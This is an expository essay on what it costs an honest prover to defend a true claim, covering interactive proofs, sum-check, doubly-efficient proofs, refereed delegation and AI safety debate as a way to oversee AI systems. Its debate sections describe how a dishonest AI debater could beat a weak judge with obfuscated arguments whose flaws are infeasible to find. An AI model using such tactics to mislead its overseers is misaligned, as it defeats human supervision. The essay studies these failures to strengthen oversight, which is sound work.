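# The cost of honesty in adversarial protocols: when a true claim can be defended cheaply and when it cannot

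## What it costs to defend a true claim

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, treats a proof as an exchange in which a *prover* tries to convince a *judge* of a claim. The judge, usually called the verifier in the literature, has little computing power, does not trust the prover, and decides by fixed rules. An adversarial protocol is such an exchange in which someone may lie. In an interactive proof, the judge questions a single prover, who may be dishonest. In a debate, an honest prover argues for the true answer and a dishonest prover argues for a false one. Computers that maintain a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central owner, settle disagreements about a program's output in much the same way.

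Adversarial protocols let a weak judge get reliable answers to questions far too hard for it to answer alone. AI safety researchers have studied one such protocol, debate, since 2018 because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. But the guarantee of reliable answers can depend on an enormous effort by the honest side. If defending a true claim convincingly takes a computation that no machine can finish, while the liar can improvise, the liar will win in practice, even if the honest side would win under perfect play.

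### An example with three colours

*Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, a set of lecture notes by Barrington and Maciel (2000), gives a small example. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. The claim is that one can colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover gives the judge a colouring, and the judge checks each line once.

Two guarantees make this a proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover of a true claim wins. If a three-colouring exists, the prover can show it and the judge will accept. *Soundness* means that a false claim loses, whatever the prover does. If the graph has no three-colouring, every attempt gives the same colour to both ends of some line, and the judge will see it. Both guarantees hold with certainty here. Protocols that use randomness usually tolerate a small chance of error, which the judge can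 shrink by repeating the exchange.

The judge has little work to do, but the prover may have a lot. No known method quickly finds a three-colouring for every graph that has one, and Barrington and Maciel remark that a proof of this kind assumes a "clever Alice" who can come up with the colouring. A prover who built the graph around a colouring already knows the colouring and doesn't have to search for it.

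Suppose a second prover argues that the graph has no colouring. As far as anyone knows, no short message would convince a judge of this directly. A debate avoids the problem by requiring whoever claims that a colouring exists to produce it or lose. If there is no colouring, the liar cannot produce one, and the honest side wins without doing any work. If there is one, the honest side must find it, while the liar only has to deny that it exists.

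### Three questions and four costs

The example separates three questions that discussions of debate often run together.

- **Existence:** is there a strategy with which the honest side wins against every liar?
- **Feasibility:** can a real machine carry that strategy out?
- **Relative cost:** must the honest side spend more than the liar?

Theorists call a computation feasible when its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length *n* of the input, such as *n*², and infeasible when it grows like 2ⁿ. In the colouring debate, a winning honest strategy always exists. It is trivially feasible on graphs without a colouring but apparently infeasible on some graphs with one, where the honest side also needs far more computation than the liar. An honest strategy can also be feasible and still take a thousand times as much computation as the lie, which matters to anyone paying for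 the computers. If an honest strategy is infeasible only against lies that are themselves infeasible to prepare, that is less alarming, because no real liar could prepare them.

Comparing protocols requires tracking four quantities: the honest side's time, the liar's time, the judge's time, and the number of *oracle* queries. An oracle is a function that a computation can query but not inspect, and it returns each answer in a single step. In the theory of AI debate, the oracle usually stands for human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, let the provers query it too, because a trained model can often predict what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries take people's time, so they count those separately.

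Their definition captures most of this in three protocol parameters: a time limit for the honest provers, a time limit for the judge, and a number of judge queries. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false claim with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. These bounds must hold even against a liar with unlimited time. This standard of efficiency is *absolute* because the honest provers' time limit stays fixed however long the liar computes.

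A *relative* standard limits the honest side's computation according to how much the opponent uses. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) aim for an honest side that wins with effort comparable to the liar's. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adopts the same idea for its central protocol and allows one debater at most a polynomial factor more computation than the other. That factor can be large. For example, *n*³ is a billion for an input of a thousand symbols.

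Protocols also differ in what the honest side must know beforehand. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes protocols in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that one fixed way of playing beats every liar, from those in which each lying strategy has some winning reply. In the second, weaker case, the reply may depend on the lie in a complicated way.

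A third yardstick is the work needed to solve the original problem without any debate. For some problems, a prover who can answer a question can prove the answer with little more work. In three-colouring, for example, a prover who can tell whether any graph has a colouring can use that ability repeatedly to build one. This does not seem to hold for every problem. *Class Description*, a catalogue of complexity classes, has an entry for "competitive" interactive proofs, in which the prover's only special power is to decide instances of the problem being proved. Under an assumption about computations of doubly exponential length, some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no such proof, so a prover needs more than the ability to decide them.

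### From short proofs to long debates

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those, such as three-colouring, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP contains those where every "no" answer has such a proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it reuses that memory over exponentially many steps. All of NP and coNP lies inside PSPACE, since a machine can try every possible proof in turn and erase each one before writing the next.

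Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* describes P ≠ NP as a conjecture, often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE. So when theorists call a debate strategy intractable, they nearly always mean that it is intractable if some such conjecture holds.

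*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used this ladder to estimate which problems a judge could settle with the help of debate. In the paper's game, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. The analysis replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge alone can settle problems in P. A judge who hears one statement from one agent can settle problems in NP, where the answer is yes if *there exists* a statement that the judge accepts. If an opponent may reply, the answer is yes if there exists a statement such that *for all* replies the judge still accepts. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE.

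The mathematics is older than its application to AI. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that branch in two ways. An existential branch accepts if at least one continuation does, and a universal branch only if all do. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and they suggested winning strategies in combinatorial games as a natural application. Complexity theorists also wrote about debates before 2018. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) calls a problem "debatable" if one debater can make the judge accept, whatever the other says, exactly when the answer is yes.

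The formal theorem of Irving and colleagues covers one direction of the equality, that a debate with a suitable judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Barrington and Maciel set out an argument that shows how. A machine that solves the problem in polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short. One debater, Alice, claims that the machine gets from its starting snapshot to an accepting one, and names the snapshot halfway through the run. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he disputes. Alice then names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After polynomially many turns, the halving reduces even an exponentially long run to a single step, which the judge checks.

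Conversely, debate can decide no problem outside PSPACE, because a machine can work out who wins any such debate by exploring every possible line of play in turn. It needs to store only the current line, so polynomial memory is enough, though the exploration may take exponential time.

Both halves of the proof assume that the honest player can do a very large amount of computation. In the halving game, Alice needs the true snapshot from the middle of an exponentially long computation, and in general the only evident way to get it is to run the machine to that point. This was Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's main objection to the 2018 framework. Their alternative, doubly-efficient debate, keeps the honest side's work polynomial.

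### One formula, played as a debate

The standard example of a hardest problem in PSPACE is to decide whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Here is a very small one:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y or z) and (x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

The formula is true if there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z makes all four brackets true. In the debate, Alice defends the formula and Bob attacks it. Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and then Alice sets z. The judge substitutes the values and checks the brackets. The table shows the result of every possible game.

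| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Result if z is true | Result if z is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| true | false | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| false | true | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| false | false | Bob wins | Bob wins |

The formula is true, so Alice is the honest side and has a winning strategy. She must set x to true and then give z the opposite value to Bob's y. If she sets x to false, Bob also sets y to false. The first bracket then requires z to be true and the second requires it to be false, so she loses even though her claim was correct.

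Alice can find the right opening only by following each line of play to its end. The variable x appears twice plain and twice negated, so counting its occurrences gives her no reason to prefer either opening. Counting endings doesn't help either, because each opening leads to two wins for Alice and two for Bob. The openings differ in which player controls whether the game reaches an ending where Alice wins. There are eight endings with three variables and about 10¹⁵ with fifty, since each further variable doubles the number.

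Shortcuts exist for many particular formulas, but a general one would overturn much of what complexity theorists believe. Suppose a fast procedure could find a winning move for whichever side had one. If it played both sides of a formula's game, Alice would win exactly when the formula is true, so one quick game would show whether it is true. Every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into a formula of this kind, so P would equal PSPACE.

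The same reasoning applies to every debate design. If the honest strategy for "yes", the honest strategy for "no" and the judge all run in polynomial time, then anyone can run the two strategies against each other and get the answer in polynomial time. Such a protocol can save the judge a great deal of work, but it cannot settle questions the debaters could not answer themselves. The exception is when one debater starts with information the others lack, such as a colouring of the graph.

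Irving and colleagues give an example in which the judge does far less work than an honest Alice, who must count the primes among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. Bob names the half in which he believes her count is wrong, she splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. An honest Alice, however, needs exact counts over enormous ranges, and the best algorithm they cite takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 time.

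*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work further. It counts the bits the judge must read and proves that a number proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every problem in PSPACE. One debater writes out the judge's entire calculation, and the other points to a single faulty step. For a calculation with a million elementary operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. The result does not reduce the honest debater's work, because it still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

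### The conjecture about lying

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the theorem and on a central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this claim holds, they expect training to push both debaters towards telling the truth. They add that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob wins if he can name somewhere better, provided the judge can compare two places. He says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. One good reply is enough to refute each bad argument, so nobody has to list every consideration. The example is persuasive for holidays, where better options and relevant objections come to mind easily. But if only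 one option in a trillion beats the liar's proposal, refuting the lie means finding that option, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

The theorem shows that a false claim has a winning refutation, but it assumes debaters who find that refutation however long the search takes. It therefore doesn't address this difficulty, because "harder" has no meaning when both sides have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call their complexity results analogies and say that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their other evidence in 2018 was modest, consisting of a small image-classification experiment and some informal games between people.

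The conjecture can also be read in at least two ways, and the 2018 theorem proves neither version. In slides on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras take it to require a feasible honest strategy that defeats every liar, including one with unlimited computing power. A reader who cares about debates between two similar AI systems might accept a weaker version, in which refuting a lie takes about as much work as constructing it.

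Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is much stronger than the opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, so they propose using the same trained model for both sides. This equalises ability, but one side's task may still be much harder than the other's. A liar can build an argument around a mistake without knowing where it is, and the honest side then has to find it. Li and colleagues credit Beth Barnes (2020) with showing that the existing protocols fail in this way between debaters of equal but limited power. In these failures, known as obfuscated arguments, both sides know that the argument is flawed, but neither can feasibly find the flaw.

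## Theorems about a single prover

In an interactive proof, the judge chooses some of its questions to the single prover at random, so it doesn't need an opponent to find the flaw in a false argument. This only works if a lie shows up almost anywhere the judge looks. Around 1990, complexity theorists found that they could use polynomials to spread a lie out in this way.

These theorems hold even against a liar with unlimited computing power, so the only times that need counting are the honest prover's and the judge's. For many years theorists cared mainly about the judge's time and put no limit on the honest prover's computing power.

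### The sum-check protocol

The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. A prover uses it to convince the judge of the total of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Take this polynomial:

g = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁

Three variables have eight such inputs, and the values of g on them add up to 8. A judge could add eight numbers unaided, but fifty variables would have about 10¹⁵ such inputs. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

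The prover claims that the total is 8. For the first message, the prover replaces x₁ with X and sums g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The term x₁x₂ contributes 2X, the term x₂x₃ contributes 1, and the term x₁ contributes 4X, so the honest message is 6X + 1. The judge checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 1 and 7, add up to 8, then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to 100. The prover must now defend the claim that, with x₁ fixed at r₁, the remaining sum is 6r₁ + 1. Two more rounds fix x₂ and x₃ in the same way. At the end, the judge computes g at the single point (r₁, r₂, r₃) and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

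A prover who falsely claims a total of 9 cannot send 6X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, and must send a different line, such as 7X + 1. Two different lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at X = 0. Unless the judge picks 0, the liar enters the second round with another false claim to defend. The table follows one such game.

| Round | Honest message | Liar's message | Judge picks | True value | Liar's value |
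|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 1 | 7X + 1 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 11X + 10 | 12X + 12 | 3 | 43 | 48 |
| 3 | 3X + 20 | 4X + 22 | 10 | 50 | 62 |

The judge computes g(5, 3, 10) = 50, sees that the liar has committed to 62, and rejects. The liar escapes only if, in some round, the judge's random number is the one point where the false line and the true one agree. With three rounds and 101 numbers, the chance is at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Goldreich gives the general bound as *md*/*q*, where *m* is the number of variables, *d* is the highest power of any one variable, and *q* is the size of the number system. If *q* is a twenty-digit prime, the chance is negligible. Extra computing power doesn't help the liar, who can easily work out where the lines agree but cannot influence the judge's choice.

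In the debate about counting primes, the judge relied on Bob to identify which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In sum-check, a false line is wrong at 100 or more of the 101 places, so the judge can choose a place at random instead of relying on Bob.

The honest prover, using the direct method Goldreich describes, evaluates g at eight points for the first message, four for the second and two for the third. With fifty variables, the prover needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ evaluations, while the judge still checks fifty short messages and evaluates the polynomial once.

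### All of PSPACE, at an exponential price

A logical formula can be turned into a polynomial by replacing "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x, since "or" can be written using "and" and "not". The polynomial equals 1 on inputs that make the formula true and 0 on the others, so its sum over all inputs counts the ways to make the formula true. A prover can show that the formula is never true by showing that this sum is 0. This lets a prover convince a judge through a conversation that a graph has no three-colouring, although no known short message would do so.

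Shamir extended the method to formulas with alternating quantifiers, using extra devices to keep the degrees of the polynomials low. This proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. For computations that are written out in full, a polynomial-time judge who questions one untrusted prover can therefore settle exactly the same problems as the judge of a debate. Computations that consult an oracle are different, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out.

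For a computation that uses *S* bits of memory, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, put the honest prover's time at 2^Ω(*S* log *S*), meaning at least 2 to the power of some constant times *S* log *S*. Some of this time is unavoidable if PSPACE contains problems as hard as theorists believe, because here, as in debate, a fast honest strategy would also be a fast way to solve the problem.

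But the prover also needs a lot of time for problems that are easy to solve. Suppose a computation on an input of length *n* needs only about log *n* bits of memory. It has few possible memory states, so it finishes in polynomial time. The prover's time, however, grows like *n* to the power log log *n*, up to a constant in the exponent, and this eventually exceeds every polynomial. For an input of a million symbols, that is roughly 10²⁶ steps if the constant is 1. The protocol adds this extra time, and later work tried to remove it.

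### Proofs that cost little more than the answer

In *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 conference paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) started from the practical case of a client that sends a computation to a server it doesn't trust and wants proof that the result is correct. The client chooses the input, so the server has no secret knowledge about it. The server can do somewhat more work than the computation requires, but the client must do much less, or it might as well run the computation. These two limits make up the doubly-efficient standard, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later applied to debate. Soundness must still hold against a server with unlimited computing power.

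Goldwasser and colleagues write the computation as a circuit made of layers of simple gates, where each gate combines values from the layer below. The prover first claims an output for the top layer. The two sides treat the values in each layer as points on a polynomial, and sum-check turns the claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. After the last layer, the claim concerns only the input, so the judge, who has the input, can check it.

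The honest prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates. The judge's time is the input length multiplied by a polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of gates. The judge therefore saves a lot of time when the circuit has many gates but few layers, as it does for work that many processors could finish quickly in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, there are about as many layers as steps, and the judge saves no time. The circuit must also follow a regular pattern with a short description, because the judge doesn't have time to read a list of all the gates.

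Goldreich gives an example that needs only sum-check. A clique is a group of dots in a graph in which every dot has a line to every other. A prover can show that a graph contains a clique of *t* dots by naming them. To show that it contains none, the prover uses a polynomial that equals 1 on each clique of *t* dots and 0 on every other choice of *t* dots, and proves to the judge that these values add up to 0. On a graph with *n* dots, the honest prover takes about *n*ᵗ steps, roughly as many as trying every choice. With a thousand dots and cliques of four, that is about 10¹² steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the judge's work is proportional to the size of the graph, which has at most half a million lines. Some searches are somewhat faster than trying every choice, so the proof takes more steps than the best search, but only by a polynomial factor.

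*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers polynomial-time computations that use little memory, even if their steps must run one after another. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, the judge's time is almost linear in the input length, and the number of rounds is constant. Goldreich states the memory limit as √*n*. He also notes that neither this result nor the one for shallow circuits contains the other.

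The method begins like the halving debate. The prover sends snapshots of the machine's memory at regular intervals, which split one claim about a long run into, say, a thousand claims about short ones. In a debate, the opponent would now name the false one. A judge who checks one claim at random would miss a single false claim 999 times out of 1,000, and checking all of them would save no work. The prover must therefore answer further questions that link the thousand claims, so that lying about one forces it to lie about many, and the judge can then find a lie by sampling.

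Chen and colleagues do this with checksums, short summaries that pin down a long table of data. The prover has to summarise a table in which each row holds the snapshots of one run. If a liar sends a checksum that fits no table close to the true one, many rows conflict with it, and a random sample of rows will expose the conflict. If the checksum fits a table that differs from the true one in only a few rows, the liar is committed to that one table, which must contain a false claim about a shorter run. Applying the same protocol to the shorter runs catches the false claim.

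The successive results differ in how long a computation they can handle. In the table below, *n* is the input length, *T* is the computation's running time, *S* is its memory, and "poly" means some polynomial in the quantities that follow it. The 2025 result is from *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, by Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai.

| Protocol | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Judge's time |
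|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | memory *S* | 2^Ω(*S* log *S*) | poly(*S*, *n*) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | regular circuits with *G* gates in *D* layers | poly(*G*) | *n* · poly(*D*, log *G*) |
| Reingold and colleagues | polynomial memory, *T* up to *n*^O((log *n*)^δ) for a small constant δ | poly(*T*) | poly(*n*) |
| *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* | polynomial memory, *T* up to *n*^O(√(log *n* / log log *n*)) | *T* · poly(*n*) | poly(*n*) |
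| Chen and colleagues | polynomial memory, *T* up to *n*^O(log *n*) | poly(*T*) | poly(*n*) |

The progress in the last three rows is on computations that take longer than polynomial time. For an input of a thousand symbols, *n* to the power log *n* is already about 10³⁰, so nobody will run the honest prover on computations that long. These results are interesting because they bear on whether IP = PSPACE itself could have an honest prover whose running time is only polynomially longer than the computation's. The most general protocol of Chen and colleagues has such a prover for every running time *T*, but the judge's time grows with 2 to the power √(log *T*). For a computation of 2ⁿ steps that is about 2 to the power √*n*, which is too much for a polynomial-time judge.

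Goldreich concludes that every problem with a doubly-efficient proof can be solved in almost linear memory. The argument uses the same search through every line of play that confines debate to PSPACE. Here the search needs only almost linear memory, because a judge who runs in almost linear time can hold only a short conversation. If some polynomial-time problem needs much more memory than that, no protocol of this type can prove its answers.

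### What a prover needs besides the answer

For claims in NP, a prover who already holds a *witness*, such as a colouring of a graph, only has to send it. A prover who wants to keep the witness secret can instead give a *zero-knowledge* proof, which convinces the judge that the claim is true without revealing anything else. With the witness, the prover can still do this in polynomial time.

A prover often gets a witness as a by-product of a computation. A prover who has run a computation has its transcript, which Goldreich notes is the usual witness in cryptographic applications. Some algorithms find a certificate along with the answer. For example, the largest flow through a network of pipes equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest capacity, so a prover can show that no larger flow exists by presenting that cut.

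A prover who can decide the problem but holds no witness may find true claims harder to prove. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) proved that some problems in NP have no competitive proof, meaning one that a prover can give using only the ability to decide the problem. The result assumes that some problems whose solutions can be checked in doubly exponential time cannot be solved in doubly exponential time by any randomised algorithm. The problems they construct are artificial and cannot be NP-complete, because the ability to decide an NP-complete problem is always enough to give a proof, as it is for three-colouring.

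Their candidate for a natural example comes from number theory. A number *x* is a square modulo *N* if it has the same remainder as some *y*² on division by *N*. Among the numbers that share no factor with 21, the squares modulo 21 are 1, 4 and 16. Suppose a prover claims that 2 is not a square modulo 21. The judge secretly picks a random *r* that shares no factor with 21, tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of either *r*² or 2*r*² on division by 21. If *r* is 5, the judge sends 4 or 8. Since 2 is not a square, *r*² is always a square and 2*r*² never is, so a prover who can recognise squares can tell how the coin fell. If the prover makes the same claim about 4, which is a square, the judge sends *r*² or 4*r*². Both are random squares, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

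So a prover who can recognise squares can prove that a number is not a square. To prove that a number is a square, the prover can show a square root, but the only known ways of finding one when *N* has many prime factors require the ability to factor *N*, and nobody knew how to factor using an oracle that only recognises squares. Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether a prover with such an oracle could prove that a number is a square in some other way. They add that a negative answer would show that factoring is harder, in this sense, than recognising squares.

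A prover with an NP oracle, which answers any yes-or-no question in NP, can decide coNP claims, such as the claim that a graph has no three-colouring, and still be unable to carry out sum-check. The formula "x and not x", for example, is never true. Its polynomial, x(1 − x), is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but the judge may pick x = 5, where the value is −20. With many variables, the honest prover has to add up exponentially many such values, and knowing that the formula is never true does not give it the total.

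As of the early 1990s, according to Bellare and Goldwasser, every known interactive proof for the hardest problems in coNP needed a prover who could do more than decide them. The best honest prover used an oracle for #P, the class of problems of counting solutions. It was unknown whether an NP oracle would be enough. The gap between deciding and proving is smaller for some larger classes. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* notes, for example, that PSPACE problems have proofs whose honest provers need only PSPACE power. The doubly-efficient protocols do not answer the question about coNP, because they tie the prover's time to the running time of a particular computation rather than to the power of an oracle.

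In the debate about three-colouring, the honest side does no work when it argues that no colouring exists. Without an opponent, the honest side has to count solutions to prove the same claim in every known proof.

### Proofs that hold against bounded liars

Cryptographers avoided several of these limits by weakening soundness. A *computationally sound proof* protects the verifier only against liars with bounded computing power. This weaker guarantee lets the honest prover prove the result of any polynomial-time computation in polynomial time, however much depth or memory the computation needs. Goldreich traces this result to a 1992 protocol by Kilian.

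Kilian starts from the fact that the transcript of a computation can be rewritten in a redundant form, so that an error anywhere shows up in many places and a judge needs to read only a few places. The rewritten transcript is too long for the judge to store, but if the prover keeps it, the prover could change it after hearing which places the judge wants to read. To prevent this, the prover first sends a short fingerprint of the whole transcript, computed with a hash function. After the judge names the places, the prover reveals them, along with enough data to check each one against the fingerprint. To change anything at that stage, the prover would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

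Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* removes the interaction between prover and verifier. The prover applies a function that behaves like a random one to the fingerprint and uses the result to choose which places to reveal, so the proof becomes a single short message that anyone can check. Micali concludes that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, and he lists the hardest coNP problems among the applications. A prover who has run a good search program on a graph and found no three-colouring can certify that the program ran correctly and found nothing. Producing this proof takes time polynomial in the running time of the search. In the direct form of sum-check, by contrast, the honest prover sums over all 2ᵐ inputs even when a clever search would have settled the case in a minute.

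Soundness now depends again on the liar's computing power. A liar who can find two texts with the same fingerprint can prove anything, and nobody has shown unconditionally that finding them is infeasible. Goldreich proves that if any protocol is sound against bounded liars but not against unlimited ones, then PSPACE contains problems that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve, and so fast randomised algorithms cannot solve everything in PSPACE. Both conclusions are widely believed but unproven, so an unconditional proof of infeasibility would be hard to find.

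Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) treat this as a practical concern in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, since blockchains use computationally sound proofs that rest on assumptions of this kind. They cite recent results, found by AI systems and still under review, that are claimed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slow any algorithm for satisfying formulas must be. If those results are correct, they imply a faster attack on a widely used problem in elliptic-curve cryptography.

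For quantum computation, so far only the weaker guarantee comes with a feasible honest prover. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gave the first protocol in which an ordinary computer checks the result of any efficient quantum computation by questioning a single quantum computer. The honest prover needs only an efficient quantum machine. The protocol's soundness assumes that such machines cannot solve *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering the solution to a system of linear equations after small random errors are added to it. A liar with unlimited time could solve that problem and cheat. A machine with polynomial memory can simulate a quantum computer, so IP = PSPACE gives a proof that is sound against every liar, but the honest prover then does exponential work. Mahadev's work left open whether a protocol with an ordinary judge can have both an efficient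 quantum prover and soundness against unlimited liars.

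## Theorems about two opposed provers

When two provers make opposite claims, the judge can leave the search for a lie to the honest one. The judge has very little to check when the dispute is about a fixed computation that always gives the same result. The honest prover runs the computation and records every step. A liar who claims a different result must depart from that record somewhere, because the same start and the same rules cannot lead to two different results. The honest prover compares the two records to find where they first differ, and the judge checks only that step.

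### Bisection

Suppose a program runs for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. Alice claims that it ends with the answer "yes", and Bob claims that it ends with "no". They agree about the program and its input, so they agree about the contents of the memory before the first step. In each round, Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob accepts or rejects her claim. If he accepts it, the dispute moves to the later half, and if he rejects it, the dispute moves to the earlier half. Either way, the new stretch is half as long, and they still agree about its start and disagree about its end.

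Say that Alice is lying, and that her snapshots are correct up to step 699,999 and wrong from step 700,000 onwards.

| Round | Alice names the snapshot after step | Bob | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | accepts | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | rejects | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | accepts | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | rejects | 655,360 to 720,896 |
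| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 699,998 | accepts | 699,998 to 700,000 |
| 20 | 699,999 | accepts | 699,999 to 700,000 |

The judge takes the snapshot after step 699,999, runs one step of the program, and sees that the result differs from what Alice claimed. A program of a billion steps would need thirty rounds instead of twenty.

Bob has run the program once and looked up twenty entries in his own record. If a million snapshots take too much storage, he can keep every 1,024th. He needs only those for the first ten rounds. Once the dispute is down to 1,024 steps, he reruns them, which adds 0.1% to his work. If Alice is honest, her job is just as easy. She reports true snapshots, and whichever halves Bob picks, they end at a step that the judge finds correct.

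Alice does no better if she makes up her snapshots as the game goes on instead of drawing them from a single false record. Bob still compares each one with his own record, so every disputed stretch begins at a true snapshot and ends at a false one. After twenty rounds, Alice must claim that one step leads from a true snapshot to a false one, which is incorrect however much computing power she has.

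This is the halving game from the PSPACE theorem, applied to a computation that the honest side can run. The honest side needs roughly as much compute as the original computation, so it needs little exactly when that computation does.

### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned this idea into a protocol for cloud computing in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and in a journal paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with little computing power sends the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude. The client settles each disagreement by checking a step, so it can reject a wrong answer even when nine servers out of ten collude, whereas a majority vote would fail.

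A real computer's memory may hold gigabytes, and the client cannot receive twenty snapshots of it, so the servers send fingerprints instead, computed with a hash function as in Kilian's protocol. They arrange the fingerprints in a tree with the memory cells at the bottom. Each entry above is the fingerprint of the two entries below it, and the single entry at the top stands for the whole memory. With 2³⁰ cells the tree has thirty levels, so a server can prove what one cell contains by supplying thirty fingerprints. The client needs to see only the few cells that the disputed step reads or changes. Its work grows with the logarithms of the running time and the memory size.

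An honest server still runs the job only once, but it must also hash the snapshots that come up in the dispute. The client saves work, but the protocol is no longer sound against a dishonest server with unlimited computing power. A server that could find two texts with the same fingerprint might agree to the correct fingerprint at the start of the disputed step and then present a false memory cell that fits it, and the client could not tell which server was lying.

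Canetti and colleagues also adapted the protocol to programs for ordinary x86 processors. Their prototype, Quin, handled Windows executables, and they tested it on live cloud servers. *Refereed delegation of computation* reports that it is practical and efficient for both the servers and the client. The programs must run the same way each time. If one reads the clock, for instance, two honest servers will produce different records, and the client will have to settle a dispute even though neither server lied.

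The journal paper contains another protocol, which takes one round and works for regular circuits with very few layers. It uses no hash function and is sound even against servers with unlimited computing power. Every one-round protocol known at the time for a single server was sound only against dishonest servers with limited computing power. The construction extends the polynomial method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in which the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

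### Fewer rounds, and secrets

Complexity theorists studied competing provers long before researchers worked on checking cloud computations. In a *refereed game*, a judge who tosses coins questions two provers with unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Unlike the judge in the debates so far, this judge may keep secrets, such as the coin tosses or what one prover has told it. According to *Class Description*, games without secrets can decide only problems in PSPACE, while games with secrets can decide those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

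Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that refereed games can settle every problem in EXP. Halving cannot do this, because a computation that runs for exponentially many steps may fill an exponentially large memory, and then neither prover can send even one snapshot of it. They instead used the translation of logic into polynomials that underlies sum-check, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts. They also showed that games with a single round of questions settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

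The theorems about two opposed provers assume that one prover is honest and set no limit on how much computation that prover needs. As with PSPACE, fast honest strategies for both sides would give a fast algorithm, which theorists do not expect to exist for the hardest problems in EXP. So a second prover extends what a judge can settle in principle, but the honest side has no fast strategy for problems this hard.

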